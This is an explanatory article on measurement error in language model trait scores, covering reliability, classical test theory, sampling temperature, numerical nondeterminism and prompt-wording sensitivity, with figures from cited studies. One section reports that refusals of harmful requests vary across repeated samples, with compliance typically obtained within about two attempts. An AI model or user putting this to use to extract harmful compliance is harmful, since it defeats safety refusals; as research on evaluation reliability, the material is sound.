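# Sources of measurement error in language model trait scores

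## What is a trait score, and what counts as error in it?

A trait score is a number that summarises a language model's tendency to behave or describe itself in a certain way, such as giving way when a user objects, refusing harmless requests or padding answers with disclaimers. Developers and researchers use trait scores to compare models. Each score is an average over several items, where an item is one question, statement or scenario put to the model. The score usually changes a little when the same model is given the same items again, or slightly different ones. Psychologists have dealt with the same problem in human tests since the early twentieth century, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

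### Two kinds of trait score

One kind of trait score comes from a questionnaire that the model answers about itself. The model rates statements such as "I am an extrovert" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the average of its ratings. Questionnaires usually include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait ("I am an introvert"), and the scorer flips those ratings before averaging. Researchers have mostly borrowed their statements from inventories written for people, especially tests of the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) instead introduces 300 new items about behaviors specific to language models, such as refusing too often or elaborating when nobody asked.

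The other kind comes from samples of behaviour. The researcher sends the model ordinary requests and has the replies rated. People can do the rating, but many studies use a judge model, a language model that rates or classifies another model's answers. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a paper on controlling a model's persona, includes the instructions for its judge model. For the trait "hallucinating", the judge model receives a question and a reply, assesses whether the reply fabricates facts to appear knowledgeable, and returns a number from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present), or the word REFUSAL if the model declined to answer. For example, the question could be about a treaty that never existed, and the model might either say that it can't find such a treaty or make up a date for it.

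Trait scores from questionnaires and from ratings of behaviour are not interchangeable. Contreras obtained both for the same 25 models, with 151 people and three judge models rating the behaviour. Across five traits, the average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap for traits taken from human psychology. Only about 24% of the associations between questionnaire traits and behaviour in tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction predicted by research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The question format may explain some of the gap. Contreras also wrote multiple-choice scenarios on the same tendencies as the agree-or-disagree statements, and the two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders.

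### Where error enters

In that study, for example, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.32 standard deviations below the average of the 25 models on self-described guardedness, the tendency to refuse ambiguous requests and act cautiously.

Contreras wrote 20 statements for each of 12 candidate tendencies, then used factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, to decide which to keep. Contreras kept 16 statements for guardedness. Another 16 statements about caution would have been just as defensible and might have given the model a different score.

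Contreras also presented each statement with a short system prompt (the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message), a five-point scale, and an instruction to answer in a machine-readable format. Changing this wrapper can change the answer. Contreras used the same wrapper throughout and ran no controlled test of paraphrases, so any effect the wrapper has on Llama 4 Maverick is present in all of that model's answers.

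The next source of error is chance. A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and samples from them, and the temperature setting controls how far the samples stray from the most likely option. Contreras set the temperature to 1.0 and made 30 runs, each a complete pass through the items with freshly sampled answers. The guardedness score is therefore based on 480 answers, which is plenty for averaging out this source of error. In the seven models that expose their probabilities, the averages over runs correlated at 0.999 with the scores computed directly from those probabilities.

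A program must next find the number in the reply. In Contreras's study this step failed for 0.04% of some 258,000 replies, too few to matter, but the failure rate can be much higher. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against lists of ten points, and could not parse the output for 30 of them. All 30 came from three of the 15 questions. Two of those questions lost every answer, so the average score came from a test of 13 questions instead of the 15 Zhu had included.

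The judge model can add error to a behaviour score by misreading a reply or by rating the same reply differently on a second reading. Researchers must also decide how to score refusals, because REFUSAL is not a number. Suppose a judge model rates two replies at 60 and 40 for some trait and marks three others as refusals. The score is 50 if the researcher drops the refusals and 20 if the researcher counts them as zeros.

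Averaging is the last step, and it removes some of the error from earlier steps. It can also add new error, most simply when the scorer forgets to flip a reverse-keyed item.

### True score, reliability and the standard error of measurement

The standard model of such errors goes back to the British psychologist Charles Spearman, who set it out in 1904 while still a graduate student, as Revelle recounts in *Charles Spearman* (2014). Psychologists now call it classical test theory. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

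X = T + E

The error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score. It follows that the variances add, Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E), and the reliability of a set of scores is the share of the observed variance that the true scores supply:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

*Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability. It finds that most evaluations already implicitly assume this model, because they treat an AI system's average score on a set of questions as its ability.

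Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score, T, as the average of the observed scores over replications of the measurement. They set aside the older idea that T is the real amount of the trait, so the word "true" is misleading. Under their definition, the investigator has to decide what counts as a replication. If it means another run with the same 16 statements in the same wrapper, then T for Llama 4 Maverick is its average over endless such runs, and the wrapper's influence is part of T. If a replication may use a new wrapper or new statements, their influence becomes part of the error, E, and the reliability will normally be lower although the model and the trait are the same. Lee and Harris hold that no definition is correct for all purposes, because the choice depends on how far the user wants the score to generalise. But the investigator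 must not choose a definition that lets a condition vary and then estimate reliability from data in which it never varied, because the coefficient will leave out the error from that condition and be too high.

The standard error of measurement puts an error bar on a single score, which reliability can't do because it is a ratio. It is the standard deviation of E, and it equals the standard deviation of the observed scores times √(1 − reliability). Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, works through a test on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error of measurement is 5 × √0.10, or about 1.58 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.2 points either side of a model's score. The gap between two models is less certain because both scores contribute error. If the errors are independent,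 the gap's standard error is 1.58 × √2, or about 2.2 points, so the gap has to exceed about 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### Random error, systematic error and validity

The E of classical test theory is random error. It varies from one measurement to the next and shrinks when the researcher averages independent measurements (four times as many will halve it). Systematic error recurs under the same procedure, so repeating the procedure does not reduce it. For example, Zhu's judge model gave credit for 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and denied credit for only 0.1% of the points that an answer contained, so its totals were 0.46 of a point too high on average. More passes with the same judge model and instructions would give a steadier average, but it would still be about half a point too high.

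Reliability coefficients do not measure this kind of error. If a judge model adds half a point to every model's score, the ranking and the reliability stay the same. The problem is worse if it adds more to some models than to others, because the extra differences between models recur on every repetition and so count as true-score variance. Lee and Harris make the same point about biased estimates of human ability, where variation in the bias raises reliability if it enters the coefficient at all.

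In questionnaires, the problem takes the form of response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one option, regardless of what the item says. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites a finding by Sühr and colleagues that models may agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. If models differ in how readily they agree with any item, those that agree most readily will score consistently higher on a scale without reverse-keyed items, which will make the scale look more reliable.

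Whether a score measures the trait it is named after is a question of validity, which high reliability does not establish. The items on Contreras's guardedness scale vary together strongly (Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of this, is 0.94), and scores from separate runs correlate at 0.965 or better. Yet self-described guardedness correlates at −0.14 with the guardedness that human raters saw in the models' replies. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but the raters scored it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average. Contreras's behaviour samples cover only 20 requests, and a broader set might show a closer link. Noisy ratings are a poor explanation for the mismatch, though, because the human ratings were more reliable for guardedness than for any other trait.

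### The object of measurement

A reliability figure describes scores for a particular set of things, called the object of measurement. These may be different models, fine-tuned variants of one model (copies that developers have trained further), or personas that one model adopts. Var(T) is the variance among them, so nobody can calculate or interpret a reliability without knowing what they are.

In the Stanford example, the observed variance is 25, of which 22.5 is true-score variance and 2.5 is error, so the reliability is 0.90. Suppose the same test were given to a group of fine-tuned variants whose true-score variance was only 2.5. If the errors were as large as before, the standard error of measurement would still be 1.58 points, but the reliability would fall to 0.50.

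Zhu found a much wider range by simulation. The objects of measurement were the science answers, and Zhu held the judge model's error rate at 4.72% while varying how much the answers differed in quality. The reliability coefficient, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no verdicts, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. On the real answers, it was 0.522 with the judge model's verdicts and 0.523 with error-free verdicts. The value of 0.52 therefore reflected the collection of answers rather than the judge model's accuracy.

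*The reliability paradox* describes the same effect in psychology experiments on people. Some tasks produce robust effects because nearly everyone shows them, and for the same reason those tasks distinguish poorly between individuals. Agreement rates also depend on how spread out the scores are. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), human raters agreed with the judge model on 27 to 29 of every 30 pairs of replies, but in each pair the judge model had scored one reply below 20 and the other above 70. This is evidence that the judge model can tell very different replies apart, but little evidence that it can tell a reply scored 45 from one scored 55.

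Naming the object of measurement also determines which variation is error. Suppose ten models are scored for sycophancy in five contexts, such as medical questions and feedback on essays. Someone choosing between the models wants a score that holds across contexts. If a model flatters more about essays than it does overall, this reader treats the difference as error and averages over contexts to remove it. Someone who wants to know where models flatter wants to measure that variation, and averages over models instead. The two readers divide the same scores differently into T and E, which is why generalizability theory, a later extension of the classical model, gives each condition of measurement its own variance component. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, accordingly has researchers state a study's goal before they validate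 an instrument, and fix the unit of analysis before they collect data.

The object of measurement is often something other than "models in general". *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits in only two models and measures how far each trait rises under steering, an intervention on a model's internal activity. It compares steered and unsteered states of one model, so a reliability computed across 25 different models, like those in Contreras's study, would not carry over to it.

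### What unreliability does to a correlation

Many uses of trait scores come down to a correlation. A developer may want to know whether a caution score predicts refusals, or whether two tests of sycophancy agree. Random error in either score weakens the correlation, and Spearman worked out by how much. If the errors in X and Y are independent of each other and of the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance between X and Y. They do widen the spread of both, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two spreads. Hence:

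observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If a questionnaire score has a reliability of 0.40, a behaviour score has a reliability of 0.60, and the traits behind them correlate at 0.50, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.50 × √(0.40 × 0.60), or about 0.24. The scores would then share about 6% of their variance, compared with 25% for the traits. By the usual approximation (80% power, 5% significance), a study needs about 29 models to detect a correlation of 0.50 and nearly 130 to detect one of 0.24. Contreras had 25 models, which is a large sample for this field.

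The formula also limits how strongly a score can correlate with any other measure. In the 2027 review, Lin gives the example of an inventory with a reliability of 0.40, which cannot be expected to correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, even with a perfectly measured criterion. Revelle describes how Spearman used the same argument on human data in 1904 to show that the low correlations between simple mental tests and school achievement were due more to poor measurement than to a weak relationship.

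Researchers can also run the formula backwards, dividing an observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. Contreras did this for all five traits. The correlation for guardedness barely changed, from −0.14 to −0.18, so unreliable measurement does not explain why the self-descriptions failed for that trait. The correlation for verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71, which suggests a real link between the models' self-descriptions and their behavior, but this result calls for caution because the human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31 and the confidence interval around the uncorrected 0.40 included zero.

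The correction magnifies noise along with signal. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated realistic experiments with a true correlation of 0.80 and got corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. The correction also depends on the errors being independent. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* derives the effect of correlated errors, which can raise or lower an observed correlation. This may happen when one judge model has rated both traits.

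## How much does a score change when the same question is asked again?

A model asked the same question twice, with the same wording and settings, will often give different answers. This is the simplest source of error in a trait score, because the measurements differ only by chance. Averaging over more runs reduces this error, but not the error from the choice of items.

### How a model draws an answer

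Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, describes how each token is chosen. The model gives a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder picks one token. That token is added to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position.

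The decoder divides each token's score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so the probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose a model has to answer Yes or No, and at temperature 1 the probability of Yes is 0.60 and that of No is 0.40. The probability of Yes rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.79 at 0.3. At temperature zero the decoder always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding, so the answer is Yes every time.

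The decoder chooses words using random-looking numbers generated from a starting number, the seed. If the seed, model, prompt, settings and arithmetic are all the same, the answer will be the same. A new seed gives a new draw from the same probabilities. Fixing the seed therefore repeats one draw without showing how typical it is.

A single token usually settles the rating on a questionnaire item, but a sample of behaviour may take hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. A reply that opens with "Sure" will therefore go on differently from one that opens with "Sorry". To measure how such differences grow, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B twice, under conditions that differed only in tiny rounding errors. The two versions of a reply commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs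 differed again almost immediately.

### What temperature zero hides

Many researchers set the temperature to zero to remove sampling error. This makes the answers repeat more often, but it does not necessarily make the score more accurate. In the Yes-or-No example, the researcher would record Yes on every run, while people using the model at temperature 1 would get No 40% of the time.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' cultural values, recounts Miller's true-or-false example, in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises a variance from 1/12 to 1/4 and the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. Both changes can be derived from simple assumptions.

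Suppose the probability of answering "true" varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. At temperature 1, the variance of those probabilities is 1/12. Individual answers also vary around their item's probability, with an average variance of 1/6, so the total variance for a single run is 1/4. At temperature zero, probabilities above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. This removes the variance within items but raises the variance between items to 1/4. The total for a single run is therefore unchanged, and the researcher can no longer average away the 1/6 by running the test again.

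If the probabilities are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the score shifts with temperature. The average probability is 2/3, which is the average score at temperature 1. But three quarters of the range lies above one half, so the score at temperature zero is 3/4. Using the temperature-zero score to estimate how the model behaves at temperature 1 therefore introduces a systematic error.

The trade-off between the two kinds of variance also appears in real data. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models on a test of reasoning about code. At temperature 0.8, most of the noise came from sampling answers, and at 0.2, most came from the choice of questions. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

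Temperature zero is not always available. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, notes that OpenAI's interface returns an error if a request to a reasoning model sets the temperature. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, omits the setting for models that don't support it and marks their scores with an asterisk. Without such a mark, a table of results "at temperature 0" may mix models that ran at different temperatures.

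### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so in theory it should give the same answer every time. It often doesn't, because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

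The answer one user gets can depend on how busy the server is, because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Another common explanation for the variation is that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines argues that this is mostly wrong, since a model's routines give identical results when the server processes an identical set of requests.

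The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

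Other measurements vary with the model and the hardware:

- **Repeated requests.** *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical requests at temperature zero. The fraction of distinct outputs was about 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run of either model produced a new text.
- **Different hardware.** Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, a small reasoning model's answers diverged on over 90% of the problems in one mathematics test. With 32-bit numbers, they diverged on 2.2%.
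- **Effect on scores.** In the same study, that model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. For two models that do not write out long reasoning, it was below 2 points.

Rounding also matters above temperature zero. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded token probabilities instead of finished texts. The probabilities varied noticeably between runs when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were close to 0 or 1. Rounding is therefore more likely to affect a trait item when the model's probability is split between two answers than when nearly all of it is on one.

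Engineers can remove this variation with batch-invariant computation, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines used it, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. But it is slower. A job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 with a first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. Gond and colleagues found that a widely used serving program processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in its deterministic mode. In one trial, a single request for deterministic output slowed ten others in its batch, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their own method generates text at full speed, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks and redoes whatever doesn't match. It reached 911 tokens per second in the same trial.

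Such methods help another laboratory reproduce a published score exactly, but they can't replace repeated sampling because they don't show how often the model would have answered differently.

### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's decision to refuse a harmful request changes when the request is repeated. Larsen gave four models 876 harmful requests from two public test sets. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

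Across the 20 replies, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed among the five replies at each temperature and among all 20.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
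| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

A request is counted in the last column if even one of its 20 replies gets a different label, so these figures make the models look more erratic than they usually are. On a stricter count, 6.7% to 12.0% of requests had fewer than 16 of their 20 replies under the most common label. When Larsen merged partial answers with refusals, leaving two labels instead of three, the average share of requests with a change fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

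At temperature zero, the changes come from rounding and from the judge model, which sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. Most differences in wording did not change the label. Qwen 2.5 wrote the same text under all five seeds for 17.6% of requests, but the label stayed the same for about 91%.

Most of the instability came from borderline requests. Among requests for copyrighted material, 89% fell below the 16-of-20 mark, while none of the requests about self-harm did. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the contrast is large. A test with mostly borderline requests will have much more sampling error than one with blatant ones.

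Larsen also worked out how many replies a researcher needs to label a request correctly. For this analysis, Larsen tested only Llama 3.1 8B, used a different judge model, and treated the majority label of the five replies at each temperature as correct.

| Replies used | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

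With all four temperatures pooled, one reply matched the majority label of 20 replies 92.5% of the time. Using three replies raised this to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. Larsen recommends one reply at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more than three at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures.

These numbers probably overstate somewhat how well small samples do, because the replies being tested also helped to decide the majority. The advice for temperature zero needs particular care because, although one greedy reply predicts other greedy replies well, this is not evidence of what the model does at temperature 1.

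The right number of replies also depends on the purpose. Larsen estimated how many attempts a user would need to get compliance in the 454 request-model pairs where at least one of the 20 replies complied. The median was two. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will ever comply needs to ask repeatedly, even if the model's average refusal rate is steady.

All four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and have openly available weights. Larsen did not test large commercial models, which may be either more or less stable.

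### What more runs can and cannot do

Larsen's percentages are for the label on a single request. But a trait score averages over many items, so the errors on individual items partly cancel. Two variances determine how much error is left.

An item's long-run average is the mean score the model would get if it answered that item endlessly many times. These averages differ because some scenarios bring out the trait more than others, and the variance of the averages is the between-item variance. Single answers to an item also vary around its average. The variance of those answers, averaged over the items, is the within-item variance.

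Now suppose the researcher puts N items to the model in each of R runs. Averaging the R answers to one item divides the within-item variance by R and leaves the item's own long-run average as it was. The mean for one randomly chosen item therefore has a variance equal to the between-item variance plus the within-item variance divided by R. Averaging over N independently chosen items divides all of this by N:

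Var(score) = (between-item variance + within-item variance / R) / N

More runs shrink only the second term, while more items shrink both.

Suppose a model flatters the user 30% of the time on a test of 50 scenarios, with a between-item variance of 0.05 and a within-item variance of 0.16. (For yes-or-no results, the two must add up to 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21.) With one run, the standard error of the score is √(0.21/50), or 0.065. Four runs reduce it to 0.042. More runs of the same scenarios cannot bring it below √(0.05/50), or 0.032.

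| Runs | Standard error for scenarios of this kind | Standard error for these 50 scenarios only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.034 | 0.013 |
| No limit | 0.032 | 0 |

The last column is for a reader who cares only about these 50 scenarios. The between-item variance then drops out, because a replication would use the same items. Lee and Harris leave the choice of whether to treat items as fixed to the investigator. Here, enough runs can remove the error entirely only if the items are fixed.

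The standard error for 200 different scenarios with one answer each is √(0.21/200), or 0.032. Treating the 200 answers from four runs of 50 scenarios as independent gives the same figure, which is too small for a claim about scenarios of this kind and too large for a claim about these 50. Writing 150 more scenarios and asking all 200 once takes the same number of answers as those four runs, and it estimates the score for scenarios of this kind about as precisely as running the original 50 indefinitely.

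The overall refusal rate on Larsen's 876 requests can be steady even when one label in ten is unstable. Suppose a researcher scores each request as refused or not refused, and the within-item variance is as high as 0.10. By the same formula, sampling then contributes only √(0.10/876), or about 0.011, to the standard error of the refusal rate from a single run.

For items with one-token answers, the researcher can sometimes reach the bottom row of the table without endless runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends analysing the token probabilities directly, which removes the sampling error. Contreras found that scores computed from probabilities closely matched averages over 30 runs, which supports this approach for questionnaires. The method is harder to use for long replies, and the probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models.

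### Evidence from capability tests

The two largest measurements of what repetition buys come from tests of ability, where each answer is right or wrong, so their numbers may not carry over to trait scores. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with five runs under each of two prompts. They calculated the largest factor by which endless runs could reduce the variance of a score from a single run:

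1 + within-item variance / between-item variance

In the flattery example this factor is 4.2, enough to cut the standard error by about half. In the programming test its median was 1.34, and it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, so endless repetition would narrow the typical model's confidence interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. The gain is small because, on about 80% of the problems, models either passed all five runs or failed all five.

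That study used a temperature of 0.3. Repeating each question would remove more measurement error at a higher temperature, or on a test with more items that the model answers inconsistently. Borderline trait scenarios are likely to be such items.

Wang, who studied the gap between two models' scores on the same questions, found repetition more useful. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the between-item variance. Sampling noise does not cancel, because each model's answers are separate draws. This noise was usually the larger part of the remaining variance, and averaging over runs reduces it.

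In the flattery example, suppose a second model has the same variances, and the two models' rates correlate at 0.8 across the 50 scenarios. The between-item variance of the difference in rates is then 2 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.02, and the within-item variance is 0.32. The standard error of the difference is 0.082 with one run, 0.045 with four and 0.020 with unlimited runs. If each model had answered a separate set of 50 scenarios, the standard error would be 0.045 even with unlimited runs.

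Wang gives an example from HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If the analysis uses one answer per question and ignores that both models answered the same questions, their scores have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging each model's repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

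How many runs to buy depends on what a new item costs. Zhou and colleagues derive the number that gives a single model's score the smallest variance for a fixed budget:

R = √(within-item variance / between-item variance × cost of an item / cost of an answer)

If writing and checking a new flattery scenario costs five times as much as generating and rating one answer, the best number of runs per scenario is √(3.2 × 5), or 4. If new scenarios cost almost nothing, the researcher should run each one once and write more of them. The researcher has to estimate the two variances first, and Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot with two or three runs was enough to do this.

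Additional runs repeat the same wording, answer format and judge model, so any error from those stays in the score. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of runs from one to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient (the reliability expected for a given design) only from 0.347 to 0.365.

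## How much does rewording or reformatting the question change it?

To find out how much a score depends on wording, a researcher has to reword the question and compare the answers. But rewording sometimes changes what the question means, in which case the scores should differ and the gap between them is not measurement error.

### Three kinds of change

A researcher can paraphrase the item, change the surrounding instructions, or change the answer format. Each kind of change can preserve the question's meaning or turn it into a different question.

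| Change | Still the same question | A different question |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the item | "I lose my temper easily" becomes "I get angry quickly" | "I lose my temper easily" becomes "I have lost my temper" |
| Changing the instructions | The request for a number from 1 to 5 moves from before the statement to after it | New instructions ask how users would describe the model |
| Changing the answer format | The options have numbers instead of letters | The options disappear and the model replies in its own words |

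Even a calm person could agree with "I have lost my temper", so that version is easier to endorse. Tests that sample behaviour have the same problem. A test of sycophancy might have the user say "I think the answer is 12". Changing this to "I believe it's 12" keeps the pressure on the model about the same, but changing it to "I teach mathematics and it's 12" increases the pressure.

Removing a question's answer options changes the task, because the model has to produce a good answer instead of recognising one. Even two formats with fixed options can measure different things. Contreras's agree-or-disagree statements and multiple-choice scenarios ranked 25 models in unrelated orders, so one format cannot replace the other.

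Averaging over many items can shrink the effect of rewording each one, but not the effect of new instructions that shift every rating together. Suppose a rewording typically moves a rating by half a point (one standard deviation) on a five-point scale. If a researcher paraphrases 16 items separately and the effects are independent, the average rating typically moves by only 0.5/√16, or about 0.13 points. If new instructions move all 16 ratings by half a point in the same direction, the average also moves by half a point.

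### When rewordings count as equivalent

Researchers can treat rewordings as a random sample of equivalent prompts if the rewordings are interchangeable. This means that, before seeing any answers, the researcher would accept any of them in place of any other and has no reason to expect a higher score from one than from another. The sample should also cover the range of wordings the score is meant to generalise to. Ten paraphrases written by one language model in one style cover a narrow range.

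When this condition holds, the effect of wording is random error, so averaging over nine wordings cuts its standard error to a third.

When a model's score differs by question format, the average across versions depends on how many versions use each format. Suppose a model resists the user's opinion in 30% of multiple-choice items and 50% of open-ended ones. The average is 40% with one version of each, but 35% with three multiple-choice versions and one open-ended version. Neither average estimates a well-defined quantity, so the researcher should report the two formats separately.

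Two items can ask about the same trait and still give predictably different scores. "I am talkative" and the reverse-keyed "I am quiet" both ask about extraversion, but a model that tends to agree with statements will usually score higher on the first. It is better to include equal numbers of both kinds than to leave the mix to chance.

### Early evidence from personality tests

An early test of wording came from Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*. They gave 300 Big Five statements, 60 per trait, to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, using three prompts that other research groups had already used to measure personality. One prompt asks how accurately a statement describes the model and gives lettered options. Another describes a person and asks how much that person is like the model, with numbered options. The third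 asks for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). These were ChatGPT's average scores:

| Trait | Accuracy, lettered options | Likeness, numbered options | Agreement, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.48 | 3.32 | 2.57 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 | 3.30 | 2.53 |
| Extraversion | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.47 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 | 3.08 | 2.68 |
| Neuroticism | 4.27 | 3.20 | 2.52 |

The temperature was 0.01, so sampling explains little of the variation. Scores on all five traits, including neuroticism, fall together from left to right, which suggests that the prompts mainly changed how ChatGPT used the scale. The order of the traits also changed, with agreeableness scoring lowest under two prompts and highest under the third.

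Gupta and colleagues made 15 comparisons for each model, each between two prompts on one trait. The difference was statistically significant in at least 14 comparisons for ChatGPT, all 15 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 11 for each of the other two Llama models.

In an ordinary task, a developer can choose the prompt that gives the most correct answers. Gupta and colleagues point out that a self-assessment has no correct answers, so a developer can't use accuracy to choose a prompt. They conclude that self-assessment tests are unreliable measures of a model's personality.

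The paper calls the three prompts semantically equivalent, which is debatable. The prompts differ in the question, the scale labels and the position of the statement, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. It does show that scores from research groups using different prompts were not comparable.

### TRAIT's measure of sensitivity

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRAIT, a test with 8,000 multiple-choice scenarios covering the Big Five and three socially undesirable traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). Each scenario has two options typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it.

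They measured sensitivity as the share of items on which the answer changes. For sensitivity to the instructions, which they call prompt sensitivity, they put each of n items to the model under three instruction templates. If the answers to item i agree under all three templates, sᵢ is 1. Otherwise it is 0. Then:

prompt sensitivity = 1 − (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Paraphrase sensitivity uses the same formula but compares the original item with one paraphrase, and option-order sensitivity compares the original order with a changed one. The table gives percentages for the Big Five, averaged over GPT-3.5 and seven open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

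| Test | Prompt | Paraphrase | Option order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory (44 statements) | 37.2 | 22.9 | 62.0 |
| IPIP-NEO (300 statements) | 44.5 | 24.5 | 62.3 |
| Anthropic's yes-or-no statements | 27.2 | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| TRAIT | 31.6 | 24.5 | 33.5 |

TRAIT has the lowest average across the three measures, but its scenarios were no more robust to paraphrase than the short statements of the human questionnaires. TRAIT did better on the three undesirable traits, with 28.1% for prompts, 16.8% for paraphrases and 28.2% for option order.

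The prompt column looks worse than the paraphrase column partly because it compares three answers, which have more chances to disagree than two. TRAIT classes each answer as high or low, so when the three answers are not all the same, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. A prompt sensitivity of 31.6% therefore means that a pair of templates disagrees on about 21% of items on average, slightly less than the 24.5% for a paraphrase.

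These figures also depend on how good the paraphrases are. Lee and colleagues had language models write them, then used software to match each paraphrase to its original among 100 questions about the same trait, which succeeded 98.8% of the time. This shows that a paraphrase is closer to its original than to other questions, but a paraphrase that is slightly easier to agree with than its original would also pass this check.

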